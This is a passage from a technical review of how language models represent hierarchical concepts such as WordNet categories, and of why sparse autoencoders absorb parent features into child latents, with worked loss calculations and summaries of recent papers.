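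This baseline and the one for held-out words rebut the claim that random groups would do just as well. But they mainly show that WordNet categories form clusters. Given such clusters, averaging explains much of why the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is at a right angle to the parent's vector. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, weighted by each child's number of words, the weighted differences between children and parent sum to zero, so their weighted average dot product with the parent is also zero. The dot products for individual children can still be nonzero.

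The random-parent baseline is weaker than it looks. Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so if they have equal length, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is about −0.71. A random parent would thus fail the test even if the model's vectors carried no meaning, and nested lists of random words would still pass it.

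None of the baselines tests the simplices. A few points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex, whether or not the categories are natural. The emotion control does not contradict Park and colleagues. By their definition, a word outside a category should have a dot product of zero with the category's vector, so joy words should centre on zero along the sadness direction. Golechha and colleagues object that this representation is poor for studying models because nobody could use it to steer both towards an emotion and towards its opposite.

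### Intermediate layers and longer names

Park and colleagues measured only the last layer, and only concepts whose words are single tokens. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at every layer in vision and language models. It represents each concept by the average of its members. Child and parent vectors had an average cosine of about 0.72, and the difference between them had a cosine near 0 with the parent. Siblings' differences from their parent had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other. Averaging could explain part of this result too. If a parent is the average of four children whose differences from it are equally long, those differences have an average cosine of −0.33.

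*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) taught an invented taxonomy to two small language models, then clustered their activation vectors for its entities, using a middle layer in one model and a later layer in the other. The clusters reproduced the entire tree. The same procedure did not recover the tree before the models learned the taxonomy, so neither the clustering method nor the choice of layer could have produced it alone.

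Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested hierarchies that include longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", a baseball player. They used five domains (locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms) and four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the relations it answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, to exclude those it had not learned.

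For each domain and each level of its hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the child's activation vector to the parent's vector at a later layer:

parent ≈ W·child + b

They estimated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes to the child's vector affect the parent's. They then approximately inverted W to get a vector for each parent, such as "part of Japan", in the space of the children. They tested on branches of the tree that they had not used to estimate W. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

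In the accuracy test, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation vector. In the causality test, they edited the child's activation vector at every layer. For "Paris is part of", they would subtract "part of France" and add "part of Germany", then check whether "Germany" had become more likely than "France". The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with those of a linear classifier, a support vector machine, for comparison:

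| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy, classifier | Causality | Causality, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Sakata and colleagues gave the classifier some of the test data because it cannot predict parents it has never seen, but it still did worse. The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in the four models.

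Because each level has its own map, the answers at different levels can contradict each other. For Leping, a city in China, the method gave India as the country but correctly gave Eastern Asia as the region. Even if one feature implies another in the model, the readout does not preserve the implication.

Identifying a parent from the activations also did not guarantee that editing those activations would work. On the examples that all four models knew, the method identified the parents of organisms in Qwen3 14B with 80% accuracy, but its edits succeeded only 12% of the time. Maps trained on one domain often identified parents in another, but edits using those maps worked much less well and almost never succeeded for some pairs of domains.

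Sakata and colleagues also argue that hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They used a measure from topology to compare the clouds of parent vectors. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this difference may come from the processing, because only the parent vectors had passed through the inverted maps.

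### Parent information and parent features

A network could represent ten breeds of dog without a separate feature for "dog". Suppose the vector for breed i is s + eᵢ, where s is common to all ten breeds and the eᵢ are perpendicular to s. A probe along s would detect dogs perfectly, and the average of the breed vectors would behave like a parent vector. A second network might have a "dog" feature with direction s and ten breed features with directions eᵢ. Both networks would produce the same activation vector for each breed, so no measurement of angles could tell them apart.

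Geometry can therefore show that a linear readout can extract information about the parent, but not that the parent and child are separate features or that later layers use the parent. The right angles also don't have to come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) approximately reproduced them in vectors built only from a model of how often words occur together.

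Two models with nearly the same geometry can also differ in how well they use a taxonomy. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions that had received further training on images and text. They applied Park and colleagues' transformation and calculated the similarity of every pair of concepts in each model. These similarities correlated at 0.95 or higher between the two versions of a model, but only at about 0.4 with distances in WordNet. Yet in six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better on text-only questions that required a taxonomy, such as whether a described scene containing a dog contains an animal.

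Interventions can come closer to showing what a network uses. Sakata and colleagues' edits show that a parent vector can affect the model's answers to questions about that parent. A stronger test would remove the common part s from a labrador's activation vector, keep the breed-specific part, and check whether the model still predicts that the animal barks. If it didn't, that would be evidence that the network relies on what the breeds share rather than on a separate association between each breed and barking.

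## Word co-occurrence as the source of tree-shaped geometry

Words for related things tend to appear near one another in text. Nava and Wyart argue that this tendency alone can give word vectors the shape of a taxonomy, even in a network with no special mechanism for hierarchies. They counted words in Wikipedia, used the counts to predict the vectors' geometry, and compared the prediction with two sets of real vectors.

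### From word counts to vectors

The theory concerns word2vec, a method that learns one vector for each word from the words around it. Nava and Wyart describe how strongly words i and j go together with a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. An entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as independence predicts, and −2 if they never do. It approaches 2 if they appear together far more often than that. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products equal these entries:

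wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ

If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they usually cannot match every entry of the matrix, and they capture only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern that gives every word a positive, negative or zero value, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along that pattern.

Nava and Wyart used only words that WordNet lists as nouns. They treated two words as nearby if they were at most 16 such words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. Their central assumption is that Mᵢⱼ depends, on average, only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet. In a small tree of organisms, "animal" and "bird" are one step apart, while "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart because the path runs through "animal". The average entry fell roughly exponentially with distance d:

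f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

Each extra step multiplies the average by about 0.29. The average also fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline isn't due only to nearby words tending to share a more specific common ancestor.

### A tree with four leaves

Take four words: "bird" and "fish", which are animals, and "flower" and "tree", which are plants. Siblings are two steps apart and all other pairs are four steps apart, so the fitted curve gives this matrix:

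| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Fish | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Flower | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| Tree | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

Its eigenvectors follow the tree:

| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | 2.16 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Animals from plants | 2.11 |
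| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Bird from fish | 1.80 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Flower from tree | 1.80 |

The split between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the split between "bird" and "fish". In the first split, "bird" and "fish" have the same sign, so their co-occurrence adds to the eigenvalue (1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105). In the second, they have opposite signs, so their co-occurrence is subtracted (1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801). Two-dimensional vectors would therefore record whether a word names an animal or a plant, but not whether it names a bird or a fish.

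Nava and Wyart prove a more general version that includes the upper words, such as "animal" and "organism". It applies to trees in which every node above the bottom level has the same number of children, if f is positive and falls with every step. Swapping two branches below the same node leaves all distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors can take two forms. Some give all words at the same level the same value, and the others contrast the branches below a single node. In the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, every word has the same sign. The leading contrast for a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast for a shorter subtree, so broad splits come before fine ones.

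Adding "organism", "animal" and "plant" to the example makes the order clearer. With the same curve, the eigenvalue of the broad split rises to about 2.71, while those of the sibling splits stay at 1.80. The broad split's eigenvalue rises because "animal" and "plant" now contribute to the contrast.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word binary subtrees of WordNet with three levels below the root, up to 5,000 for each root word. For each tree, they compared the matrix that the curve predicts with the dot products within each of two sets of vectors. The first set was word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions, which they computed directly from the Wikipedia counts. The second was the whitened token vectors of Gemma 2B, the model that Park and colleagues had tested.

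Splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so their eigenvectors can mix freely. The researchers therefore compared the whole space spanned by the top k eigenvectors, predicted and actual:

g(k) = (1/k)‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

The columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the two sets of eigenvectors. The score is 1 if they span the same space and averages k/15 for random spaces. Both word2vec and Gemma scored well above a baseline with the vectors shuffled among the words. A stricter control kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. The real arrangement still scored higher, so the result does not come merely from choosing 15 related words.

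The word2vec test is partly circular, because the curve and the vectors come from the same counts. It still tests whether a two-parameter curve, fitted to averages over the vocabulary, can predict the arrangement of individual trees. Gemma's vectors are a more independent test, but only 21 root words had enough descendants for the main experiment. A version with smaller trees had 144 roots, most of which scored above the stricter control.

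Nava and Wyart also found a much weaker match in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, using a single name such as "Cat" as input. Researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders to internal activations like these rather than to the token vectors at the output.

### Right angles without steering

Park and colleagues derived the right angle between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector from how steering should behave. Nava and Wyart repeated the measurement on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve and WordNet distances, and the cosine was again close to zero.

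The vectors for individual words do not form these right angles. In the small tree, the dot product of "animal" with "bird" minus "animal" is f(1) − f(0), or about −1.39, which gives a cosine of −0.60. But Park and colleagues' vector for a concept also depends on the words below it in the tree. If the animal concept is the plain average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", its dot product with "bird" is 0.90 and its squared length is 0.95, so its cosine with "bird" minus the animal concept is only −0.04. Nava and Wyart likewise found that the angles were not exactly right angles, even in vectors without noise.

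Nothing selected the artificial vectors for clean steering, so the approximate right angles in Gemma are not evidence that training selected its vectors for that purpose. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to the model without having arisen for that reason.

The experiment shows that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce tree-shaped geometry, but not that it shaped Gemma's. The artificial vectors are built to encode distances in WordNet, and vectors that encoded those distances for another reason would give the same angles. The main baseline replaces each parent with a random concept, so it has the same weakness as the baseline in Park and colleagues' tests.

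Editing the text would be a more direct test. Karkada and colleagues did this for the months of the year, whose word vectors form a circle. They removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts, and the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". If taxonomies work the same way, "bird" and "fish" might have related vectors even in a corpus where they never appear together.

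### Learning broad distinctions first

Eigenvalues describe the vectors after training. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), an earlier paper, explains why a network would also learn the broad splits first. It studies a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity such as ReLU, so its output is the input multiplied by two matrices.

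They analysed the table of items and properties with a singular value decomposition, which breaks it into patterns much like the eigenvectors above. If training starts from very small weights, a pattern with singular value s takes a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to learn, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's initial strength. Strong patterns are therefore learned much sooner. In a network with a single matrix, the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s.

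Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, that the animals move and the plants have roots, and that each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the times are:

| Pattern | Singular value | Time, two matrices | Time, one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
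| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Between times 4.3 and 6.9, the network with two matrices has learned that a salmon is an animal but cannot yet fully distinguish it from a canary. With only the first two patterns, its "can fly" output for the salmon would be half the full value. The third pattern later reduces this output to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones, and prove that a network with one matrix never makes them.

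For larger taxonomies, they generated data by passing each property down a tree, giving it a small chance of changing along each branch. The singular values again decreased from broad distinctions to fine ones. Nava and Wyart point out that this theory does not cover learning from raw text, which does not come with a list of properties for each item.

Language models seem to learn broad categories early. According to *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), GPT-2 distinguishes classes of verbs before it gradually learns how individual verbs behave. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints of the Pythia models and found that WordNet's broadest word categories, such as nouns for animals, became decodable from the output vectors between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. They tested only broad categories, so this result does not show that finer ones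 came later.

### Passages and single tokens

Nava and Wyart's counts concern words that appear near each other, whereas the features of a taxonomy usually describe what a single word refers to. An entry M in the matrix means that two words appear together (2 + M)/(2 − M) times as often as independence predicts, so the fitted curve can be compared with the strict definitions:

| Pair | Steps apart | Nearby in a passage, relative to independence | Both true of one token, relative to independence |
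|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1 | 1.80 | 1/P(parent) |
| Grandparent and grandchild | 2 | 1.18 | 1/P(grandparent) |
| Siblings, such as bird and fish | 2 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Cousins, such as bird and flower | 4 | 1.01 | 0 |

"Bird" and "fish" appear together slightly more often than chance would predict, although nothing is both a bird and a fish. Justeson and Katz, in *Co-occurrences of Antonymous Adjectives*, found that antonyms such as "big" and "little" also share a sentence much more often than chance would predict. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, add that such pairs tend to occur close together and in a preferred order.

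The broad-to-fine order depends on siblings being similar in the data, and exclusion on its own would work against it. If the entries for "bird" and "fish" and for "flower" and "tree" were −0.166 instead of 0.166, the sibling splits would have eigenvalues of 2.13 and the broad split only 1.77, so the fine distinctions would come first. Saxe and colleagues describe the same effect in their model, where negative similarity between the categories at one level makes a network learn that level sooner.

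In language models, the similarity between sibling concepts and their parent can come from shared contexts. *Distinguishing paradigmatic semantic relations* (Schulte im Walde, 2020) gives the example "The boy/girl/person loves the cat", in which the siblings "boy" and "girl" and their parent concept "person" can all fill the same position. The same contexts predict all three words, even though only one can come next.

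*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) bases its theory on a matrix that records which words ever follow which contexts. It connects the matrix's singular values to the learning times described by Saxe and colleagues. In a small data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

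An experiment with an artificial language shows that siblings do not have to appear together for tree-shaped geometry to form. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a transformer on five-word strings with categories nested at three levels. Each string contained exactly one word from each main category, so words from sibling subcategories never shared a string. In plots of the word vectors, the main categories had separated by training step 24,000, their subcategories by step 69,000 and the smallest groups by step 134,000.

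Ranking a word's neighbors by shared contexts can also give a different order from ranking them by distance in WordNet. In a tree, a child is closer to its parent than to its sibling, but two siblings may be better substitutes for each other than for their parent. In an example from *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection* (2020), "owl" shares more contexts with "crow" and "vulture" than with "animal".

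Transformers may group related contexts even when those contexts share no next words. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on toy languages in which every context had only one possible answer. In one language, an input such as "dark red, small circle" always led to the label "red circle", and each combination of colour and shape had its own label. The models still grouped inputs by colour and shape early in training. Later, the larger models moved towards keeping all labels equally far apart. However, the inputs shared individual words, so statistics linking single words to labels could still have produced the early groups.

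A sparse autoencoder receives one activation vector per token, but that vector also carries information about the earlier text. It may therefore contain both token features, such as "this word refers to a bird", and passage features, such as "this passage is about birds". Counts from Wikipedia describe passage features better than token features, and they cannot establish how often token features violate independence.

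### Where concepts do not form a tree

WordNet is not quite a tree, because a concept can have several parents. For example, WordNet classifies every dog as both a canine and a domestic animal. To obtain a tree, Nava and Wyart kept only the parent with the longest path to the root and broke ties alphabetically. For dogs, this rule keeps "canine" and discards "domestic animal". Real branches also differ in size and depth, so the symmetry behind the theorem holds only approximately.

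Words with several meanings are another difficulty. Nava and Wyart matched each word to a single meaning and dropped the unclear cases, leaving 11,735 word-meaning pairs from 17,566 words, but the counts for a remaining word can still mix its different uses. A language model can use context to separate these uses. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became closer to a circle from layer to layer.

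Some attributes cut across the taxonomy. Birds, flowers and cars can all be blue, so "blue" is neither a child of "bird" nor exclusive with it. A tree would need a separate "blue" under every kind of thing. Saxe and colleagues discuss the same problem with "male" and "female", which link items from distant branches. In their theory, such an attribute can have its own pattern spanning the branches, alongside the patterns for the tree.

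Whether a network learns that pattern depends on how many properties go with the attribute. For categories that do not overlap, Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as

C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

Here Kₒ of the Nₒ items belong to the category, and K_f of the N_f properties are typical of it. SNR measures how much more common those properties are in the category than elsewhere. The network learns the category only if its coherence, C, is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties has a coherence of 1.26. A category of 200 items with only three typical properties has a coherence of 0.47, so the network doesn't learn it despite its size. This fits the intuition that "dogs" is a more natural category than "blue things", although blue things overlap with other categories.

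Other concepts have an order or a position instead of a parent in a hierarchy. For example, months repeat in a cycle, and cities have geographic locations. Nava and Wyart suggest that a word has attributes of all these kinds at once, and that its place in a hierarchy is only one influence on its vector.

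## Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorbing a parent into its child

A sparse autoencoder can distort nested features even if the network represents them cleanly. Chanin and colleagues prove this by calculating the training loss, assuming the network has one direction for a parent feature and another for its child. They compare the sparsity penalties of a range of autoencoders that all reconstruct the activations perfectly. The penalty is lowest when the child's latent includes the parent's whole direction and the parent's latent does not fire on the child.

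### The calculation

Let w_dog and w_lab be the network's directions for "dog" and "labrador", which are perpendicular and have length 1. Every active feature has strength 1. Other features have their own perpendicular directions and their own latents, so we can ignore them in the proof. That leaves three kinds of input: no dog, a dog of another breed (x = w_dog) and a labrador (x = w_dog + w_lab).

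The autoencoder has two latents for the pair and no biases. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a decoder vector dᵢ and the activation zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x). A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

e₁ = w_dog − δw_lab, d₁ = w_dog

e₂ = w_lab, d₂ = w_lab + δw_dog

At δ = 0, each latent tracks one feature. At δ = 1, the first latent does not fire on labradors, and the second adds both directions.

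| Input | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog of another breed | 1 | 0 | w_dog |
| Labrador | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w_dog + w_lab + δw_dog = w_dog + w_lab |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty can distinguish these autoencoders. Let p₁₁ be the probability of a labrador and p₁₀ that of a dog of another breed. The expected total activation, which an L1 penalty multiplies by λ, is

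p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sparsity term falls by p₁₁ as δ goes from 0 to 1. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with four artificial features, the parent was on in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. At these rates the term falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The weight λ affects the size of this reduction but not its direction, so even a very small penalty favours full absorption. The autoencoder they trained at these rates learned the pattern for δ = 1.

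### Holding the decoder vectors at length one

The proof has a gap because it lets the child's decoder vector grow to length √2 at δ = 1. Even without absorption, doubling both decoder vectors and halving both encoder vectors would cut the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.15, so a fair comparison has to fix the decoder vectors' lengths.

The length of d₂ is √(1 + δ²). Dividing d₂ by this number and multiplying e₂ by it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but raises the second latent's activation on a labrador to √(1 + δ²). The total activation on a labrador is then

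(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty for a labrador has slope −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), which is negative for every δ. As δ goes from 0 to 1, this penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41, and the expected penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by about 41% less than in the original proof. Some researchers let the decoder vectors vary in length and multiply each activation by the length of its vector in the penalty. Dorrell shows that this version has the same optimal solutions up to scaling, and in this example it gives the same penalty.

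Fixing the lengths also lets us compare full absorption with dictionaries outside the family that Chanin and colleagues considered. If every decoder vector has length 1, the total activation is at least the length of the reconstruction, by the triangle inequality. The activation vector has length 1 for a dog of another breed and √2 for a labrador. Full absorption achieves both minimums because each kind of input has a latent whose decoder vector points in the same direction. Without a decoder bias, no other dictionary that reconstructs these inputs exactly can have a lower L1 cost. If the two features were independent, there would also be a third kind of input, a labrador that is not a dog, and two latents could not match all three directions.

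Assuming exact reconstruction is a simplification, because under an L1 penalty, shrinking each activation slightly lowers the loss. With the activations that minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂), the loss on a labrador is 2λ − λ²/2 without absorption and √2λ − λ²/4 with full absorption. The loss with full absorption is lower for every λ below 2, the point at which the separate latents stop firing.

### Counting latents instead of adding activations

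An L0 penalty counts active latents, so the lengths of the decoder vectors do not affect it. A labrador activates two latents at every δ below 1 and only one at δ = 1, so the expected count stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1, where it drops to 0.25. Full absorption again gives the lowest penalty, but an exact count would not push gradient descent toward it, because small increases in δ below 1 do not change the count.

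*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) describes a common way around this problem. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every activation below a threshold θ to zero and trains with a smoothed version of the count. The dog latent then stops firing on labradors once 1 − δ is less than θ, so partial absorption is enough to reduce the number of active latents by one. Zeroing this activation adds a squared error of less than θ².

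A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption can improve its reconstruction. Suppose the budget is one latent per input. On a labrador, the autoencoder keeps the second latent and drops the first, which leaves a squared error of (1 − δ)² in the dog direction. The expected error falls smoothly from 0.05 without absorption to 0 with full absorption, so gradient descent can follow it. With a budget of two and no other features, both latents would fit and absorption would not reduce the error.

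Absorption can still help with a larger budget if other features compete for it. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK autoencoder, which applies the budget to the average over a batch of inputs, on 12 artificial features with k = 2. The parent was on in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those, while the other ten features were each on in 15%. An average input therefore had 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active features, slightly more than the budget. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to represent them to 1.90. The trained autoencoder showed clear absorption despite having no L1 penalty.

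The table compares these versions at the original rates, with decoder vectors of length 1 except in the first row. The last row adds a penalty that does not favour sparsity.

| What training minimises | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activation, decoder lengths free | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Total activation | 0.30 | 0.281 | 0.271 |
| Number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
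| Squared error with a budget of one latent | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Sum of squared activations | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

If the penalty were on squared activations, full absorption would incur the same penalty as no absorption, and the penalty would be lowest when the two latents each supplied half of the dog direction. Full absorption is therefore the best choice specifically because a sparsity penalty favors few active latents or a small total activation.

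### When a child's latent can carry its parent

Full absorption is another use of the freedom that Peng and colleagues pointed out, to rewrite a nested pair without changing the activation vector:

f_dog w_dog + f_lab w_lab = (f_dog − δf_lab)w_dog + f_lab(w_lab + δw_dog)

The autoencoder computes the right-hand side, with f_dog − δf_lab as the activation of the first latent. Activations can't be negative, so the rewriting works only if f_dog is at least δf_lab on every input.

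The proof relies on every labrador being a dog to meet this condition. If an input contained a labrador but no dog, f_dog would be 0 and the condition would fail for any δ above 0. The labrador latent would add a dog direction absent from the input, producing a squared error of δ². With λ = 0.01, full absorption lowers the loss by about 0.006 on each ordinary labrador, so one such exception would cancel the reduction from about 170 of them.

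If the strengths of the two features always vary in proportion, full absorption remains exact. If they vary separately, the smallest ratio of f_dog to f_lab limits how much of the parent the child's latent can absorb. Suppose that "labrador" always has strength 1 while "dog" ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 on labradors. The reconstruction is exact up to δ = 0.8, and the L1 penalty falls as δ rises to that value. The dog latent still fires weakly on most labradors to supply the rest of the dog feature. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption and also found it in trained dictionaries.

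An L0 penalty favors absorption less when feature strengths vary, because a latent that fires weakly counts as much as one that fires strongly. Using one fewer latent then introduces some error. If the labrador latent supplies the average dog strength and the dog latent does not fire, the expected squared error on a labrador equals the variance of the dog strength. Absorption lowers the loss only if this variance is less than λ, the penalty for one active latent.

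The assumption of perpendicular directions matters less for an isolated pair of features than in superposition. If the cosine between w_dog and w_lab is c, full absorption lowers the L1 penalty for a labrador from 2 to √(2 + 2c), which is less than 2 for every c below 1. For example, the penalty falls to 1.73 at c = 0.5 and to 1 at c = −0.5. As long as the two directions differ, encoder vectors exist that separate the features. In superposition, many other features overlap with those encoder vectors, so neither dictionary reconstructs its inputs exactly, and the proof does not cover that case.

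### Several exclusive children

The argument extends to multiple breeds. If each breed i has its own latent with decoder vector wᵢ + δᵢw_dog, and the dog latent has encoder vector w_dog − δ₁w₁ − δ₂w₂ − …, then the dog latent has activation 1 − δᵢ on a dog of breed i. If the breeds are mutually exclusive, each δᵢ affects only inputs with breed i. The earlier calculation therefore applies to each breed separately, and the sparsity penalty is lowest when every breed's latent absorbs the parent completely.

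Latents for children that can occur together cannot all carry the full parent direction. "Labrador" and "puppy" are both children of "dog", and a labrador puppy activates both. If both latents carried the full dog direction, the reconstruction would contain it twice, giving a squared error of 1. For the reconstruction to stay exact, the values of δ for children that occur together must sum to no more than 1.

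Suppose that dogs appear in 25% of inputs and that each breed with its own latent accounts for 5%. Any other dogs are of no particular breed. The two cost columns give the expected total activation with decoder vectors of length 1:

| Breeds with their own latent | Inputs on which the dog latent fires, after absorption | Cost without absorption | Cost with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.271 |
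| 2 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.333 |
| 5 | Never | 0.50 | 0.354 |

With four breed latents, the dog latent fires only on dogs outside those four breeds. A researcher who examines only the inputs on which it fires most strongly may still mistake it for a general dog latent. With five breed latents, every dog is covered by one of them and the dog latent never fires. This leaves five specific latents and none for the general concept, which is the outcome of feature splitting.

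Absorption can gradually become splitting. Suppose four breeds have their own latents and all the remaining dogs belong to a fifth. The dog latent then fires only on the fifth breed, and it reconstructs those inputs better if its decoder vector also includes that breed's direction. Once it does, it is the latent for the fifth breed. Five latents can then reconstruct every dog, but if one of them represented dogs in general, one breed would have no latent.

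This fits two of Chanin and colleagues' examples from language models. In one autoencoder, "starts with L" was split into one latent for upper-case L and another for lower-case l. These two children are mutually exclusive and together cover every word that starts with L. Thousands of words start with S, and an autoencoder has specific latents for only some of them, so a general "starts with S" latent remained, but it does not fire on some S words, such as "short". Chanin and colleagues regard ordinary splitting as less of a problem, because the two latents for L are easy to identify, while the exceptions to a general latent seem arbitrary.

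A dictionary might also keep the parent's latent and drop the children's. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this would be cheaper. Confusingly, they use "absorption" for this opposite outcome, in which a parent's latent replaces those of its children. In their model, each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the family, rᵢ is specific to the child, and all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. An input is the sum of the directions of its k active children. With an L0 penalty, the two options cost:

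- one latent per active child: λk, with no error
- one latent for the parent: λ + α²k, because it leaves out what is specific to each child

Using the parent's latent alone gives a lower loss than using one latent per child only if λ(k − 1) is greater than α²k. With two active children, λ must be greater than 2α². With one active child, the left side is 0, so the condition can never hold. Mutually exclusive children are never active together, so for them one latent per child always gives the lower loss. Zhang and colleagues' model therefore leads to the same conclusion about breeds, that an L0 penalty favours specific latents over the general one if there are enough latents.

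### From the loss to a trained dictionary

Training does not necessarily find a solution just because its loss is low, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that training favours absorption only if the autoencoder learns weights of the form in their proof, or is restricted to them. Their four-feature experiment shows that training can find this solution in a simple case.

Tang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where training can get stuck. They prove that if an encoder can produce a dog latent that responds to all four breeds in their example, then another encoder can produce a dog latent that responds to only three, with a separate latent for the fourth. They connect this pattern to *partial minima*, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss.

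Their analysis uses only the reconstruction error and considers inputs with one active feature at a time, so it doesn't cover a parent and child with separate directions being active together. It also shows that the absorbed pattern is possible, but not that it has a lower loss. If absorption happens because training gets stuck, better optimisation should reduce it, but if absorption lowers the loss, better optimisation should produce more of it. The four-feature experiment favours the explanation that absorption lowers the loss, since the autoencoder ended at the solution with the lowest penalty.

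A stronger theorem covers all dictionaries for a single nested pair. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that the mathematician Lionel Levine proved it in a research agenda. The best dictionary has one vector along the parent and one along the normalised sum of parent and child, which is the solution for δ = 1. The theorem assumes that each input receives the best possible activations, whereas a real encoder has to compute them in a single step. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) poses the general case, with many overlapping features that occur together in arbitrary patterns, as an open problem. The problem is to determine when every optimal dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges some of them.

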